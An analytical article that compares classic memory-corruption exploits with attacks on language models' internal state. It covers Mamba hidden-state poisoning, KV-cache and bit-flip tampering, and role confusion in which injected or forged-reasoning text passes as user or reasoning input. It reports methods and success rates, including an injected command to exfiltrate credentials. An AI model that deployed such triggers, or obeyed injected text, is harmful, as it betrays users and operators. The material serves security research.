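# What decades of memory-corruption defenses suggest about state-corruption attacks on language models

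## Memory corruption, and what it means to corrupt a language model's state

Memory corruption is a software failure in which an attacker's input changes memory the programmer did not mean it to change. It is among the oldest problems in computer security. The Morris worm exploited such a flaw to infect thousands of computers in the late 1980s, and attackers have since used similar flaws to take over web servers, browsers and office programs. Programmers and chip makers have responded with a long series of defenses, several of which now run on nearly every computer.

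Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, have a different kind of memory. As a model processes text, it computes a large set of numbers, called its internal state, and carries them forward from word to word. Everything it writes depends on these numbers. Some published attacks use text alone to cause state corruption, in which a model loses, overwrites or misattributes information in its internal state that the designer meant it to keep. People who defend models would like to borrow from software defenses, and how much they can borrow depends on how closely state corruption resembles memory corruption.

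### How a ninth byte makes an administrator

A running program keeps nearly everything in one long row of bytes. Each byte holds a number from 0 to 255 and has a numbered position, called its address. The row holds both the program's instructions and the data they work on, such as names, passwords and pictures. Whether a byte is treated as a letter or as part of an instruction depends only on how the processor uses it.

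The row also holds data that the program uses to track its own execution. When one function calls another, the processor saves a return address, the position of the instruction to run when the call ends, in a region called the stack. The stack also holds functions' local variables, so text that a stranger typed can lie a few bytes away from the address that determines what the program does next.

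Suppose a login program written in C sets aside eight bytes for the user's name and stores a flag called isAdmin in the bytes right after them. Zero means an ordinary user, and any other number means an administrator. The program copies whatever the user types into the name field without checking its length. Typing "abcdefgh" fills the field exactly. *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities* (Chen, 2026) uses the input "abcdefgh!" in an exercise for students at the University of Maryland. This input has nine characters, and the ninth overwrites part of the flag. Computers store an exclamation mark as the number 33, which is not zero, so at the next check the program grants the user an administrator's powers, even though the user has not guessed a password or supplied any instructions.

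C permits this because it leaves bounds checking to the programmer. The source code declares the field as eight bytes long, but the compiler adds no check to stop the program from writing a ninth.

The trick works only if something valuable sits directly after the field in memory. The textbook for CS 161, Berkeley's computer security course, uses nearly the same program in *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities* and notes that such layouts are rare in practice. But an attacker who can overflow a variable on the stack doesn't need a lucky layout, because every function call puts a return address there. An input long enough to run past the function's variables overwrites that address, and when the function finishes, the processor jumps to the new address. In the classic attack, the new address points to machine instructions that the attacker sent in the same input.

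### The stages of an exploit

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2013 paper by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, divides memory exploits into at most six steps. First, a pointer, which is a variable that holds an address, comes to point past the end of its object or at an object the program has already deleted. Second, the program reads or writes through that pointer. Third, an internal value changes or leaks out. Fourth, the attacker has to know what to change the value to. Fifth, the program uses the corrupted value. The sixth step, running code, occurs only if the attacker wants to do so. The steps can also loop, because a corrupted value may itself be a pointer, which allows another stray write.

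The attack on the name field ends after five steps. The attacker can easily choose what to write, because any nonzero byte works, and the attack succeeds as soon as the program tests the flag.

Four coarser stages are enough for a comparison with language models: a flaw allows a stray write, a trusted value changes, the program uses that value, and the attacker achieves an effect. Five families of defense act at different points in this sequence.

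| Defense | What it does | Where it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Rule out access beyond an object's end or after its deletion | The stray write |
| Canaries | Put a secret value beside trusted data, where an overflow would destroy it | The changed value, before the program uses it |
| Address randomization | Puts the program's parts at unpredictable addresses | The change, since the attacker no longer knows what to write |
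| Control-flow integrity | Checks that each jump goes to a destination the design allows | The use of the value |
| Non-executable memory | Keeps the processor from running data as instructions | The effect |

Only memory-safe languages remove the flaw. The other defenses are mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit but leave it in place. Operating systems can make a program's code read-only, but they can't protect everything of value this way. Most return addresses have to stay in writable memory, as Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) explain in a shorter version of the survey.

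None of the four mitigations helps against the name-field attack, because that attack changes no return address, diverts no jump and runs no injected code. Szekeres and colleagues class it as a data-only attack. They explain that such attacks are hard to stop because whether a variable is critical to security depends on what it means, so a defender has to protect every variable. Language models have a similar but more severe problem.

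### From telephone tones to prompts

Comparisons between old software flaws and language models usually start with the problem of sending commands and data through the same channel. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) illustrates it with the American telephone network of the 1960s. Playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone let the caller telephone for free, and the hacker John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change its signaling tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret, but it could not prevent this whole class of attacks while commands to the switch travelled along the same path as voices. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 moved the commands to a separate channel, so tones played by a caller no longer controlled the switch.

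Schneier sees the same fault in the buffer overflow, where a long string of data turns into commands, and in SQL injection, where outside text becomes part of a database command. His latest example is prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction contained in untrusted text, such as an email, as though its user had given it. Schneier thinks the telephone company's solution, separating the path for data from the path for commands, is unavailable for language models, since they are useful because the text they receive changes what they do. He expected piecemeal defenses but allowed that someone may eventually find a way to separate the two paths.

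Others have since made the same comparison. Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at (2025), also starts with signals mixed into telephone calls, then turns to data that a computer misreads as code, and finally to language models. Kirschenbaum (2026), in *In the AI Era, Language is Now an Attack Surface*, asks the reader to imagine a telephone network in which any sentence in any voice might work as an operator's command. Schneier (2025) reports no cure yet in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*.

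The argument about channels is good, but it covers only part of memory corruption. It fits the attack on the return address, in which the attacker's data ends up running as code, but not the case of the name field, where one piece of data only overwrites another. Attacks on language models divide in a similar way. Some get a model to treat a stranger's text as an instruction, and others make it lose what it had read before.

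Schneier also writes that models "self-modify based on their input data", which conflates training with prompting. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. A prompt changes only the model's internal state, so it matters what that state consists of.

### What a language model carries forward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to recompute them. The model uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, picks the most probable token. The model then adds the chosen token to its input and repeats the process.

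A disturbance in the internal state may have no visible effect. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) point out in *From Token Changes to Task Failures* that under greedy decoding, the output changes only at a step where the disturbance reverses the order of the two leading candidates. But the model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token can alter everything that follows.

Models differ in how they consult earlier text. A transformer, the most common design, uses attention. At each layer every token yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the layer multiplies that token's query q with the key k of each earlier token, which gives every earlier token a score:

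score of token j = (q · k_j) / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The layer then adds up the value vectors in these proportions. Two earlier tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a third token with a score of 4 is added, it gets a weight of 0.87, and the first token's weight drops from 0.88 to 0.12, although its key and value haven't changed. New text in a transformer can therefore reduce the influence of old text without overwriting it.

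The model stores the keys and values of the whole text in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Hossain, Saha and colleagues observe in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025) that engineers have mostly treated this cache as an implementation detail, even though every later prediction draws on it. Serving programs also share the cache between customers. One such program, vLLM, divides it into blocks of 16 tokens, and when many requests begin with the same text, they all read a single physical copy of the blocks for that text.

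Recurrent models have no such store of separate tokens. They squeeze everything they have read into a hidden state of fixed size and update it with each token. In Mamba, a recurrent design of the type known as a state space model, the update has the following form, as Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, set it out:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

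y_t = C_t h_t

Here h is the hidden state, x is the incoming token's vector and y is the output. A_t controls how much of the old state is kept, and B_t controls how much of the new token is added. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number, 10. If A_t is 0.9 and the new token contributes 1, the result is 10, of which 9 is old. If A_t is 0.01 and the new token contributes 5, the result is 5.1, of which only 0.1 is old. In Mamba, A_t and B_t both depend on the incoming token, so new text affects how much of the earlier text the model keeps. The recurrent layers cannot recover what an update erases, because they cannot look back at earlier tokens. Hybrid models also have attention layers, which can recover some of the erased information.

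In chatbots and agents, the model receives a conversation as a single stream of tokens. By convention, the surrounding software adds tags that mark parts of the stream with a role, such as system, user or tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, stress that roles carry authority. The operator's system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model should treat tool output, such as a fetched web page, as information and never as instructions. But the tags are also tokens, and whether the model tracks them in its internal state depends on what it learned in training.

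### Text, cache writes and flipped bits

Researchers have damaged the workings of language models by three routes, and the word "corruption" turns up for all of them.

In the first route, which is the one "state corruption" refers to, the attacker only writes text that the model will read. Le Mercier and colleagues report short phrases that overwrite much of a Mamba model's hidden state, so that it can no longer answer questions about what came earlier. Ye and colleagues report text that a model internally represents as coming from a trusted source because it sounds like that source, regardless of how the text is tagged. Anyone who can get an agent to read a web page or document can try this.

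Writing directly to the cache requires much more access. Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter the prompt or the weights but can change stored keys while the model runs, for example through a compromised serving program. Filters that inspect the prompt cannot detect these changes. On a standard test of finding answers in a passage, they cut the score from 77.4 to 7.2. With a mild version of the attack and no defense, accuracy on a different task was 60 percent. The models were small and are now old, so the figures are best taken as proof that the cache matters. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) describes a cruder method that replaces whole blocks of a cached conversation with others and can steer the conversation toward a topic the attacker chooses.

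An attacker may not need access to the serving program. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighboring rows, and it works across the boundaries between users of the same machine. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated one flip in a cache block that many requests shared. The flip reached every request that read the block, nothing in the serving program checked for it, and the wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes.

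Bits can also flip in a model's weights, and the harm depends on which bit flips. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the example of the number 1.5 in a common 32-bit format. Flipping the sign bit makes it −1.5, and flipping the last bit changes it by about a ten-millionth. Flipping the highest exponent bit is far worse and turns 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10^38. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in a graphics processor's memory in this way, and they cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent with one flip.

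They found only eight flips on the card they attacked, all of a kind that error-correcting memory repairs. But *GPUThor* (2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off, including two triple flips that error correction would have neither repaired nor detected.

Flipping bits in a model's weights is ordinary memory corruption, not state corruption as defined above, because weights are not internal state. Tampering with the cache is also ordinary memory corruption. In both cases an attacker changes stored bytes outside the program's normal operation, and the existing defenses apply almost unchanged. When an attacker uses only text, memory corruption is just an analogy, and an imperfect one.

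### A state with no bounds to violate

If a name field has eight bytes, a write to the ninth is an error whatever value it stores there. A checker can detect the error by comparing the address with the field's limit, without interpreting the data, such as whether it marks a user as an administrator. Memory-safe languages block every write that crosses a limit, so defending against data-only attacks in this way doesn't require a list of the variables that matter.

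A model's internal state has no comparable limit. Call the weights W, the input text x and the resulting state F(W, x). If a bit flips in the cache, the stored state no longer equals F(W, x), and in principle an operator can detect this by recomputing the state. This takes some care, because results can also depend on which requests the server processes together. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiments, repeated runs without a flip gave identical outputs, but changing that grouping altered 11 percent of the answers on a programming task. A checksum on the stored block avoids the problem, since vLLM never rewrites a full block.

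Now suppose the attacker only adds text, changing the input to x′. The state is then F(W, x′), the correct result for that input, so recomputing it gives the same numbers and every checksum matches. But the state may no longer represent the user's instructions, or it may represent text from a web page as the user's.

The size or type of a change to the model's state also doesn't reveal an attack, because legitimate text can cause the same changes. A user who writes "the meeting is on Tuesday after all" wants the model to stop relying on Monday. If the same sentence appears in a stranger's email, the model should perhaps report it to the user without changing the calendar.

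We can therefore call a state corrupt only by comparing it with a reference from outside the computation. Ye and colleagues use the declared role. They treat the tags around a token as the truth about its source and check whether the model's internal state matches. Le Mercier and colleagues use recall. They put information early in the prompt and a trigger after it, then ask questions that only the early information can answer. A model might fail either test and pass the other, because confusing sources and obeying the wrong person is a different failure from losing a fact.

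Neither provenance tags nor recall gives as firm a boundary as the length of an array. A tag records where text came from, but a tool's output is supposed to influence the answer, and no tag specifies when the model has gone from using that output to obeying it. Recurrent models lose information in ordinary use, even without an attack, because a fixed-size hidden state cannot hold everything. A forgotten fact is therefore evidence of an attack only if the model recalls it when given the same prompt without the trigger, and someone had decided beforehand that the model should retain it.

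## Overwriting the memory of recurrent language models

The hidden state of a recurrent model is the closest thing in a language model to a field that a program can overwrite. Le Mercier and colleagues call their attack on it hidden state poisoning. They tested how well Mamba and several other models answer questions about earlier text after a short phrase meant to erase that text.

### How the input sets the rate of forgetting

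Mamba updates its hidden state with the rule introduced earlier:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

If A_t were constant, every token would shrink the old state by the same proportion. Mamba instead computes A_t from the token itself:

Δ_t = softplus(Linear(x_t))

A_t = exp(Δ_t A)

Linear is a weighted sum with learned weights, and softplus turns the result into a positive number, the step size Δ_t. A is also learned and is negative, so A_t lies between 0 and 1. If A is −1, the model keeps 95 percent of the old state at a token with a step size of 0.05, and 30 percent at a token with a step size of 1.2.

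This dependence on the input, called selectivity, distinguishes Mamba from earlier state space models. It lets a model keep a name in memory through filler text and clear its memory when the subject changes.

Each token keeps only a fraction of the old state, and these fractions multiply from token to token. Suppose again that the hidden state is a single number. Six tokens that each keep 95 percent leave 74 percent of the old state. If each keeps 30 percent, only 0.07 percent is left, so an old value of 10 shrinks to 0.007 before the new tokens' contributions are added.

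A real hidden state holds many numbers, which can fade at different rates. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore work with an upper limit. Suppose every token in a phrase shrinks the old state to at most a fraction ρ of its size. After L tokens,

size of what remains ≤ ρ^L × size of the old state

If the phrase's last token adds a contribution of size m, that contribution outweighs the remainder once

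L > log(size of the old state / m) / (−log ρ)

For an old state 100 times as large as m, a fraction of 0.3 requires four tokens and a fraction of 0.95 requires 90.

We can learn little about attacks from this derivation alone. In Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, every token keeps only a fraction of the hidden state, so a long enough passage of ordinary prose meets the same condition. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model responds to some tokens strongly enough for a short phrase to meet it. Each Mamba layer also has a second path that carries the current token around the hidden state, and we can't tell from the theory how much this path weakens the effect. Mamba-2 also divides the state into groups and applies one fraction to each, so a single small value clears a whole group, but a phrase has to clear many groups at the same time.

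Le Mercier and colleagues looked for overwriting in Mamba's first layer. They compared the hidden state after an abstract followed by a six-token nonsense phrase with the state after the phrase alone. Their measure was cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The strongest phrase gave 0.997, so the abstract had left very little trace. But at that similarity, the part of the first state at right angles to the second is still about 8 percent as long as the whole, and the rest of the model might be able to use it.

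Most of the phrases tuned to overwrite the first layer also did less damage to the model's answers than plain English sentences did, so overwriting that layer is not enough. The researchers propose a second stage in the middle layers, where unusually large activations accompany the failures. The same team's detector, *CLASP* (2026), uses these activations as a warning sign.

### Testing what a model remembers

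The benchmark uses the abstracts of 120 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Each abstract has two true-or-false questions, one of each kind. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and a person checked them with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The papers are recent, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

In the main test, a prompt consists of one abstract, the trigger (a phrase intended to cause forgetting), six unrelated abstracts, and questions about the first abstract, in that order. The clean score comes from the same prompt without the trigger. Abstracts average 261 tokens, so even without an attack the model must retain the first one over nearly 1,600 tokens of unrelated text.

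The seven plain-language triggers borrow devices from prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier text or a forged reply that makes it look as if the model has already answered. Because guessing gets half of the questions right, the researchers report a skill score that measures how far a model rises above guessing:

skill score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

A model that answers 75 percent of the questions correctly scores 0.5, and a model that guesses scores about 0.

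| Model | Design | Clean score | With the seven plain-language triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.242 | 62 percent lower on average |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | Recurrent | 0.117 | Between 0.058 and 0.267 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | Close to 0 | 41 percent higher on average |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 on average |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | Between 0.992 and 1.000 |
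| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | At least 0.900 with six triggers, 0.683 with one |

The 62 percent figure for Mamba applies to prompts without a defensive instruction. When a reminder to concentrate on the first abstract is placed just before the questions, the average drop is about 40 percent. An earlier version of the paper reported a drop of 71 percent, which was too high largely because of a scoring fault. The script found each answer by counting characters, and one trigger threw the count off by one, so the script read "True" as "rue" and marked all 960 answers wrong. With correct scoring, Mamba got 59.7 percent of the questions right with that trigger and 61.5 percent without it, so the trigger had almost no effect.

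Even the corrected percentage makes the effect sound larger than it is, because Mamba retained little of the abstract even without a trigger. Its clean accuracy of 61.5 percent was poor, though well above chance for 960 questions. Five of the seven triggers lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and the other two by less than 2 points. The most effective triggers removed most of what Mamba had retained.

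A warning at the start of the prompt to disregard any demand to forget lowered Mamba's clean score from 0.242 to 0.192 but raised its score under most of the triggers. The reminder before the questions raised both scores. This fits the account of a fading memory, since a recurrent model has to carry the warning through the trigger and all the later text, whereas the reminder comes after them.

### Forgetting, obeying or losing the thread

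A lower score could also mean that the model followed an instruction to forget. To check this, Le Mercier and colleagues compared two forged replies with nearly the same wording. Mamba's accuracy fell 7.5 points after the reply stating that the earlier text was unsafe and gone, and it still fell 5.4 points after the one stating that the text was safe and would be kept. Following the instruction therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

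But the comparison doesn't show that the information was missing from the hidden state. A forged reply also resembles the end of one exchange and the start of another. A model trained only to continue text might treat everything before the reply as part of a finished exchange and not use it, even though the hidden state still contains the facts. Wrong answers alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the hidden state, could help.

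The study also has no pair of models that differ only in design and start with good recall. Pythia, a transformer control, matches Mamba in size and training data, but its clean score is so close to zero that it has almost no room to fall, and a 41 percent improvement changes it by only hundredths. To address this objection, the researchers added another transformer, SmolLM3, which kept nearly perfect scores under every trigger. However, SmolLM3 was trained to follow instructions and Mamba was not, and the researchers know of no openly available Mamba of similar size that was.

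The evidence for Mamba-2 is weaker still. Some of the seven triggers lowered its score and others raised it. An automated search then tested 95 triggers, and 37 brought the score to zero. Most of those 37 were forged replies, so luck is unlikely to account for them all. But the clean score was only 0.117, so the drop to zero was small. That score means 134 correct answers out of 240, which pure guessing would match or beat about one time in 25.

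### Attacks on hybrid models

Hybrids matter more in practice, and the plain-language triggers had little effect on them. Jamba has 52 billion parameters, and seven-eighths of its sequence layers are Mamba layers, yet it answered almost every question correctly with every trigger. Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, scored above its clean result with six triggers and dropped to 0.683 with the seventh. The seventh trigger also caused the scoring fault with Mamba, but that fault probably doesn't explain Nemotron's drop, because it would have produced a score near zero.

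One trigger did bring Jamba's score to zero. It contained a special token, a reserved marker for the end of a text. The same trigger also brought Pythia to zero, although Pythia has no recurrent hidden state to overwrite, and Le Mercier and colleagues accept that this failure probably isn't specific to recurrence. Jamba's zero may also be unreliable. In their full results, they mark Mamba's zero on the special token alone as a product of the scoring fault. The skill score is zero whether a model guesses or a script misreads all its answers, so Jamba's result could have the same cause.

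The argument about hybrids rests on a different experiment, which uses an existing benchmark for prompt injection. The model has a task, such as deciding whether a message is spam, and the text it is given contains an instruction to do something else. The attack score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model performs the attacker's task. The experiment compares the injected instruction on its own with the same instruction after a trigger that combines escape characters, an order to ignore earlier instructions and a forged reply.

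| Model | Instruction alone | After a forged reply | After the combined trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

The combined trigger raised Jamba's attack score from 0.490 to 0.743 but lowered the score of Llama-3.3-70B, a pure transformer, from 0.272 to 0.165. The researchers take this contrast as evidence of a weakness specific to recurrence. But they also report that the trigger's order to ignore earlier instructions caused Llama-3.3-70B's drop. That order alone lowered the model's score to 0.142, perhaps because the model recognized it as an attack or applied it to the injected instruction as well.

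The forged reply makes a better comparison because it caused most of Mamba's recall loss. It multiplied the attack scores of Jamba and the larger Llama each by 1.46. Jamba's score rose more in absolute terms, by 0.22 compared with 0.13 for the larger Llama, and the smaller Llama's score fell slightly, so the three models don't form a clear pattern. The experiment also didn't measure what Jamba remembered. It shows that Jamba is easy to inject and that forged replies make it easier, but not that an overwritten hidden state is the reason.

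### Why attention can find what recurrence has lost

A transformer's attention cache grows with the text, and the number of comparisons needed to read a prompt grows with the square of the prompt's length, whereas a recurrent layer does a fixed amount of work per token. The extra memory and computation let attention look up each earlier token.

In an attention layer, a trigger can draw weight away from the abstract but leaves its keys and values intact. When the question comes, its query can still match those keys, give them far higher scores than the trigger's, and bring the abstract's values back into the computation. In a recurrent layer, only what the trigger and the later text have left in the state is available when the question comes.

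A few attention layers seem to be enough for this. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, gave twelve models questions that need two lookups. A typical prompt states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asks where the ball is. The researchers copied the vector passed between layers at the end of one prompt into a second prompt, where Alice is somewhere else, and checked which place the model then favored. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid related to Nemotron-3-Nano, only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. These four accounted for 95 percent of the step from "Alice" to a place. The recurrent layers mainly carried the name forward to them.

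This division of labor leaves hybrids with some exposure. The attention layers form their queries from vectors that have passed through recurrent layers, so damage to the hidden state could still spoil the lookup. The benchmark of abstracts hardly tests this, because each question names the paper or method it is about, which supplies most of what the query needs. Kale and colleagues also found that in some hybrids, the answer comes partly from the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. Writing a different fact into that memory multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7. They edited the memory directly, which an attacker who can only supply text cannot do.

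Hybrids are now common. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 releases, using model makers' technical reports, model cards and published configurations. It classes 17 of the 27 releases from January to September 2026 as hybrids, including models that only mix different kinds of attention. Nine of the 27 combine recurrent layers with attention, compared with 6 of 25 in the two years before. Five of 11 leading models with downloadable weights in September 2026 also combine the two: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three versions of Qwen3.8. All 11 keep some way to look up earlier tokens.

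These newer hybrids differ from the models in the poisoning study. They have about three recurrent layers for each attention layer, while Jamba has seven. None of the nine uses Mamba. Most use Gated DeltaNet or a relative of it, which, like Mamba, lets each token influence how fast the state fades but uses a different rule for writing to the state. Le Mercier and colleagues tested only Mamba and Mamba-2 designs, so their results are a reason to test the newer models but give little basis for predicting how those models would respond.

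### How close this comes to a buffer overflow

An attacker who knows a program's memory layout can work out which value an overflow will change. A hidden state has no such layout because information from many tokens is mixed across the same numbers, and a trigger weakens much of it at once. The benchmark measures only general recall of an abstract, so it provides no evidence that an attacker could remove one chosen rule and leave the rest.

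The two attacks also differ in what a defender can recover. When an overflow destroys the old value of a flag, the program cannot recover it unless another copy exists. Lost text is just as hard to recover from the hidden state. Someone who knew every later token could in principle run the update backwards, but rounding errors would overwhelm the 0.07 percent that remains, and the model has no operation for doing this. However, the software around the model usually still has the prompt, so it can delete the trigger and run the model again if someone notices the problem.

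The largest difference is how much control the attacker gains. Overwriting a return address lets an attacker choose which instruction the processor runs next. As far as the recall tests show, hidden state poisoning only erases information the model should have retained, which gives an attacker much less control than choosing what replaces it.

An attack can succeed by erasure alone when safety depends on the model remembering something. The attack on the name field didn't require a carefully chosen value either. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that an agent could forget an access restriction or that a passage is marked confidential, though their experiments don't cover agents. If such a rule is the only thing preventing a disclosure, losing it has the same effect as granting permission. An attacker who wants the model to take a specific action still has to supply text that the model will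 treat as an instruction.

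## Text mistaken for a trusted source inside transformers

The tag on a fetched web page marks it as tool output, and whoever wrote the page does not control that tag. Agents still sometimes follow commands in web pages. The model may internally represent the command as coming from a tool and follow it anyway, or it may represent the command as coming from the user. Ye and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They call this role confusion, meaning that a model internally represents text as coming from a role other than the one in its tag.

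### A probe trained only on tags

Measuring role confusion required probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a token's role from the model's internal state. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could score well just by recognizing stylistic features such as questions, without using the role tags, because role and style go together in those conversations. Text in user tags consists mostly of questions and requests, while text in reasoning tags, where a model works through a problem before answering, reads like notes.

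Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text that weren't conversations and made five versions of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. The words in the five versions are identical, so a classifier can tell them apart only by how the tags change the model's internal state. The researchers also added filler text so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role, and they excluded the tag tokens themselves.

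Each probe reads one layer. It takes the vector h that the layer computes for a token and calculates a score for each role r:

score of role r = w_r · h + b_r

Training sets the weights w_r and b_r, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then averaged the probabilities over all the tokens in a passage. A passage that "reads as reasoning at 85 percent" has an average reasoning probability of 0.85, usually at a middle layer. They accepted a probe only if it also recognized the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations that it had not been trained on.

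### One conversation under three sets of tags

The first test used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probe scored the model's reasoning at 85 percent for reasoning, compared with 3 percent for the user's questions and 5 percent for the answers. When the researchers deleted the role tags, the reasoning still scored 83 percent, although the probe had learned only the effects of tags and should have found little without them. They then put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if a user had pasted it in. The reasoning-style text scored 85 percent as reasoning and 2 percent as user text.

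In this conversation, writing in the style of reasoning had the same measured effect as a reasoning tag, and the style outweighed a user tag. In a larger test with 200 real conversations and four models, Ye and colleagues put the users' text in tool tags, the tags in which a command hidden in a web page reaches an agent.

| Model | In user tags, reads as user text | In tool tags, reads as user text | In tool tags, reads as tool output |
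|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 percent | 87.6 percent | 9.3 percent |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 percent | 85.2 percent | 10.1 percent |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 percent | 78.7 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 percent | 75.7 percent | 19.5 percent |

The tags have a small effect. Nemotron-3-Nano, the hybrid from the recall tests, gives similar results to the three transformers, so role confusion isn't limited to models built only from attention layers.

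For the system role, position matters more than the tag. The researchers inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation that had no other tags. The prompt scored about 5 percent as system text, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100 percent.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) suggests how training could produce such habits. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on conversations, 90 percent of which had no speaker markers, so the model had to infer the speaker from the content. They then trained it on clean conversations with special role tokens. By the end, the model handled clean conversations almost perfectly and resisted fake tags, but it still misidentified the role of text that imitated another role's content. The tags and content always agree in clean conversations, so training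 does not penalize a model for continuing to rely on content.

### Measured confusion and successful attacks

Ye and colleagues next tested whether attacks succeed more often when role confusion is greater. They gave gpt-oss-20b access to a command line and asked it to summarize a web page that contained a command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which attributed it to the user. They ran 1,000 attempts and scored how strongly the command read as user text before the model began responding to it. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest scores and 70 percent of the time in the group with the highest.

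Framings that claimed to come from the user made up only 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by score. The probe might therefore have detected the claim, and the claim might have worked for some other reason. In a regression that held the declared role fixed, each additional 10 percentage points on the user score was still associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. But the framings also differed in format and wording, either of which could raise both the score and the success rate, so the rise from 2 to 70 percent is only a correlation.

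The association also appears in newer models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted role probe as a detector on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The probe distinguished harmless prompts from successful attacks better than from failed ones.

An experiment that deliberately changed the style gives better evidence of cause. Forged reasoning, which imitates a model's own notes and concludes that a harmful request is allowed, had gotten six OpenAI models to comply about 60 percent of the time. Without it, the same models refused nearly all of these requests. When another language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept its argument, success fell from 61 to 10 percent. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged text's average reasoning score fell from 79 to 29 percent. One partial rewrite lowered the score to 42 percent and success to 26 percent, while another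 hardly changed either. Deliberately absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones, so the quality of the argument made little difference.

This is good evidence that style causes the attack to succeed, but weaker evidence that it does so through role confusion, because a rewrite changes many things in the internal state at once. Plain prose might, for example, make a false policy easier to recognize as false. To isolate role confusion, an experimenter has to change the internal state without changing the text.

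### Editing the state directly

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, did this, mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B. They defined role a little differently, as the distinction between a command the model should carry out and a command that is only material, such as a line in a note to summarize. They averaged the internal state over examples of each kind and took the difference, which gave them a "role direction" at each layer:

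d = (mean for instructions − mean for data) / length of that difference

One test paired a request for the weather with a request for a calculation and swapped only the part of the state that lies along d. At layers 18 to 22, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98 percent of cases. Swapping everything except that part switched it in 4 to 7 percent. Both prompts were genuine user requests, so the result is weaker evidence for a causal role signal than it looks. If moving along d can turn a weather request into a calculation, d must carry information beyond role.

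The team also studied attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter injected commands while using tools. They paired runs in which the agent obeyed the injection with similar runs in which it resisted. When they copied the state vector at the last token before the action from an obedient run into a resistant one, the attack succeeded 65 percent of the time. Copying in the opposite direction cut success in the obedient runs to 15 percent. The text stayed the same, so the vector at that position largely determines what the agent does. But the vector contains everything that differed between the two runs, including much that is unrelated to role.

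A narrower edit reduced only the part of the state along d, and only where it exceeded its average on harmless prompts. On a controlled set of attacks, this edit lowered the success rate from 46 to 26 percent. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the same kind of edit left the success rate near its initial 34.6 percent, but using a direction computed from Slack runs in which the model obeyed or resisted the attack lowered it to 21.2 percent. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

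Yet the role direction predicted fairly well which AgentDojo attacks had succeeded. Given one obedient run and one resistant run, the obedient run scored higher about 84 percent of the time. A signal can therefore predict an attack's outcome even when editing the signal barely changes that outcome. This counts against a simple reading of the 2-to-70 percent result, but it doesn't refute role confusion. Yu and colleagues studied instructions and data, not user tags and tool tags, and neither team edited the state along the directions that Ye and colleagues' probes use.

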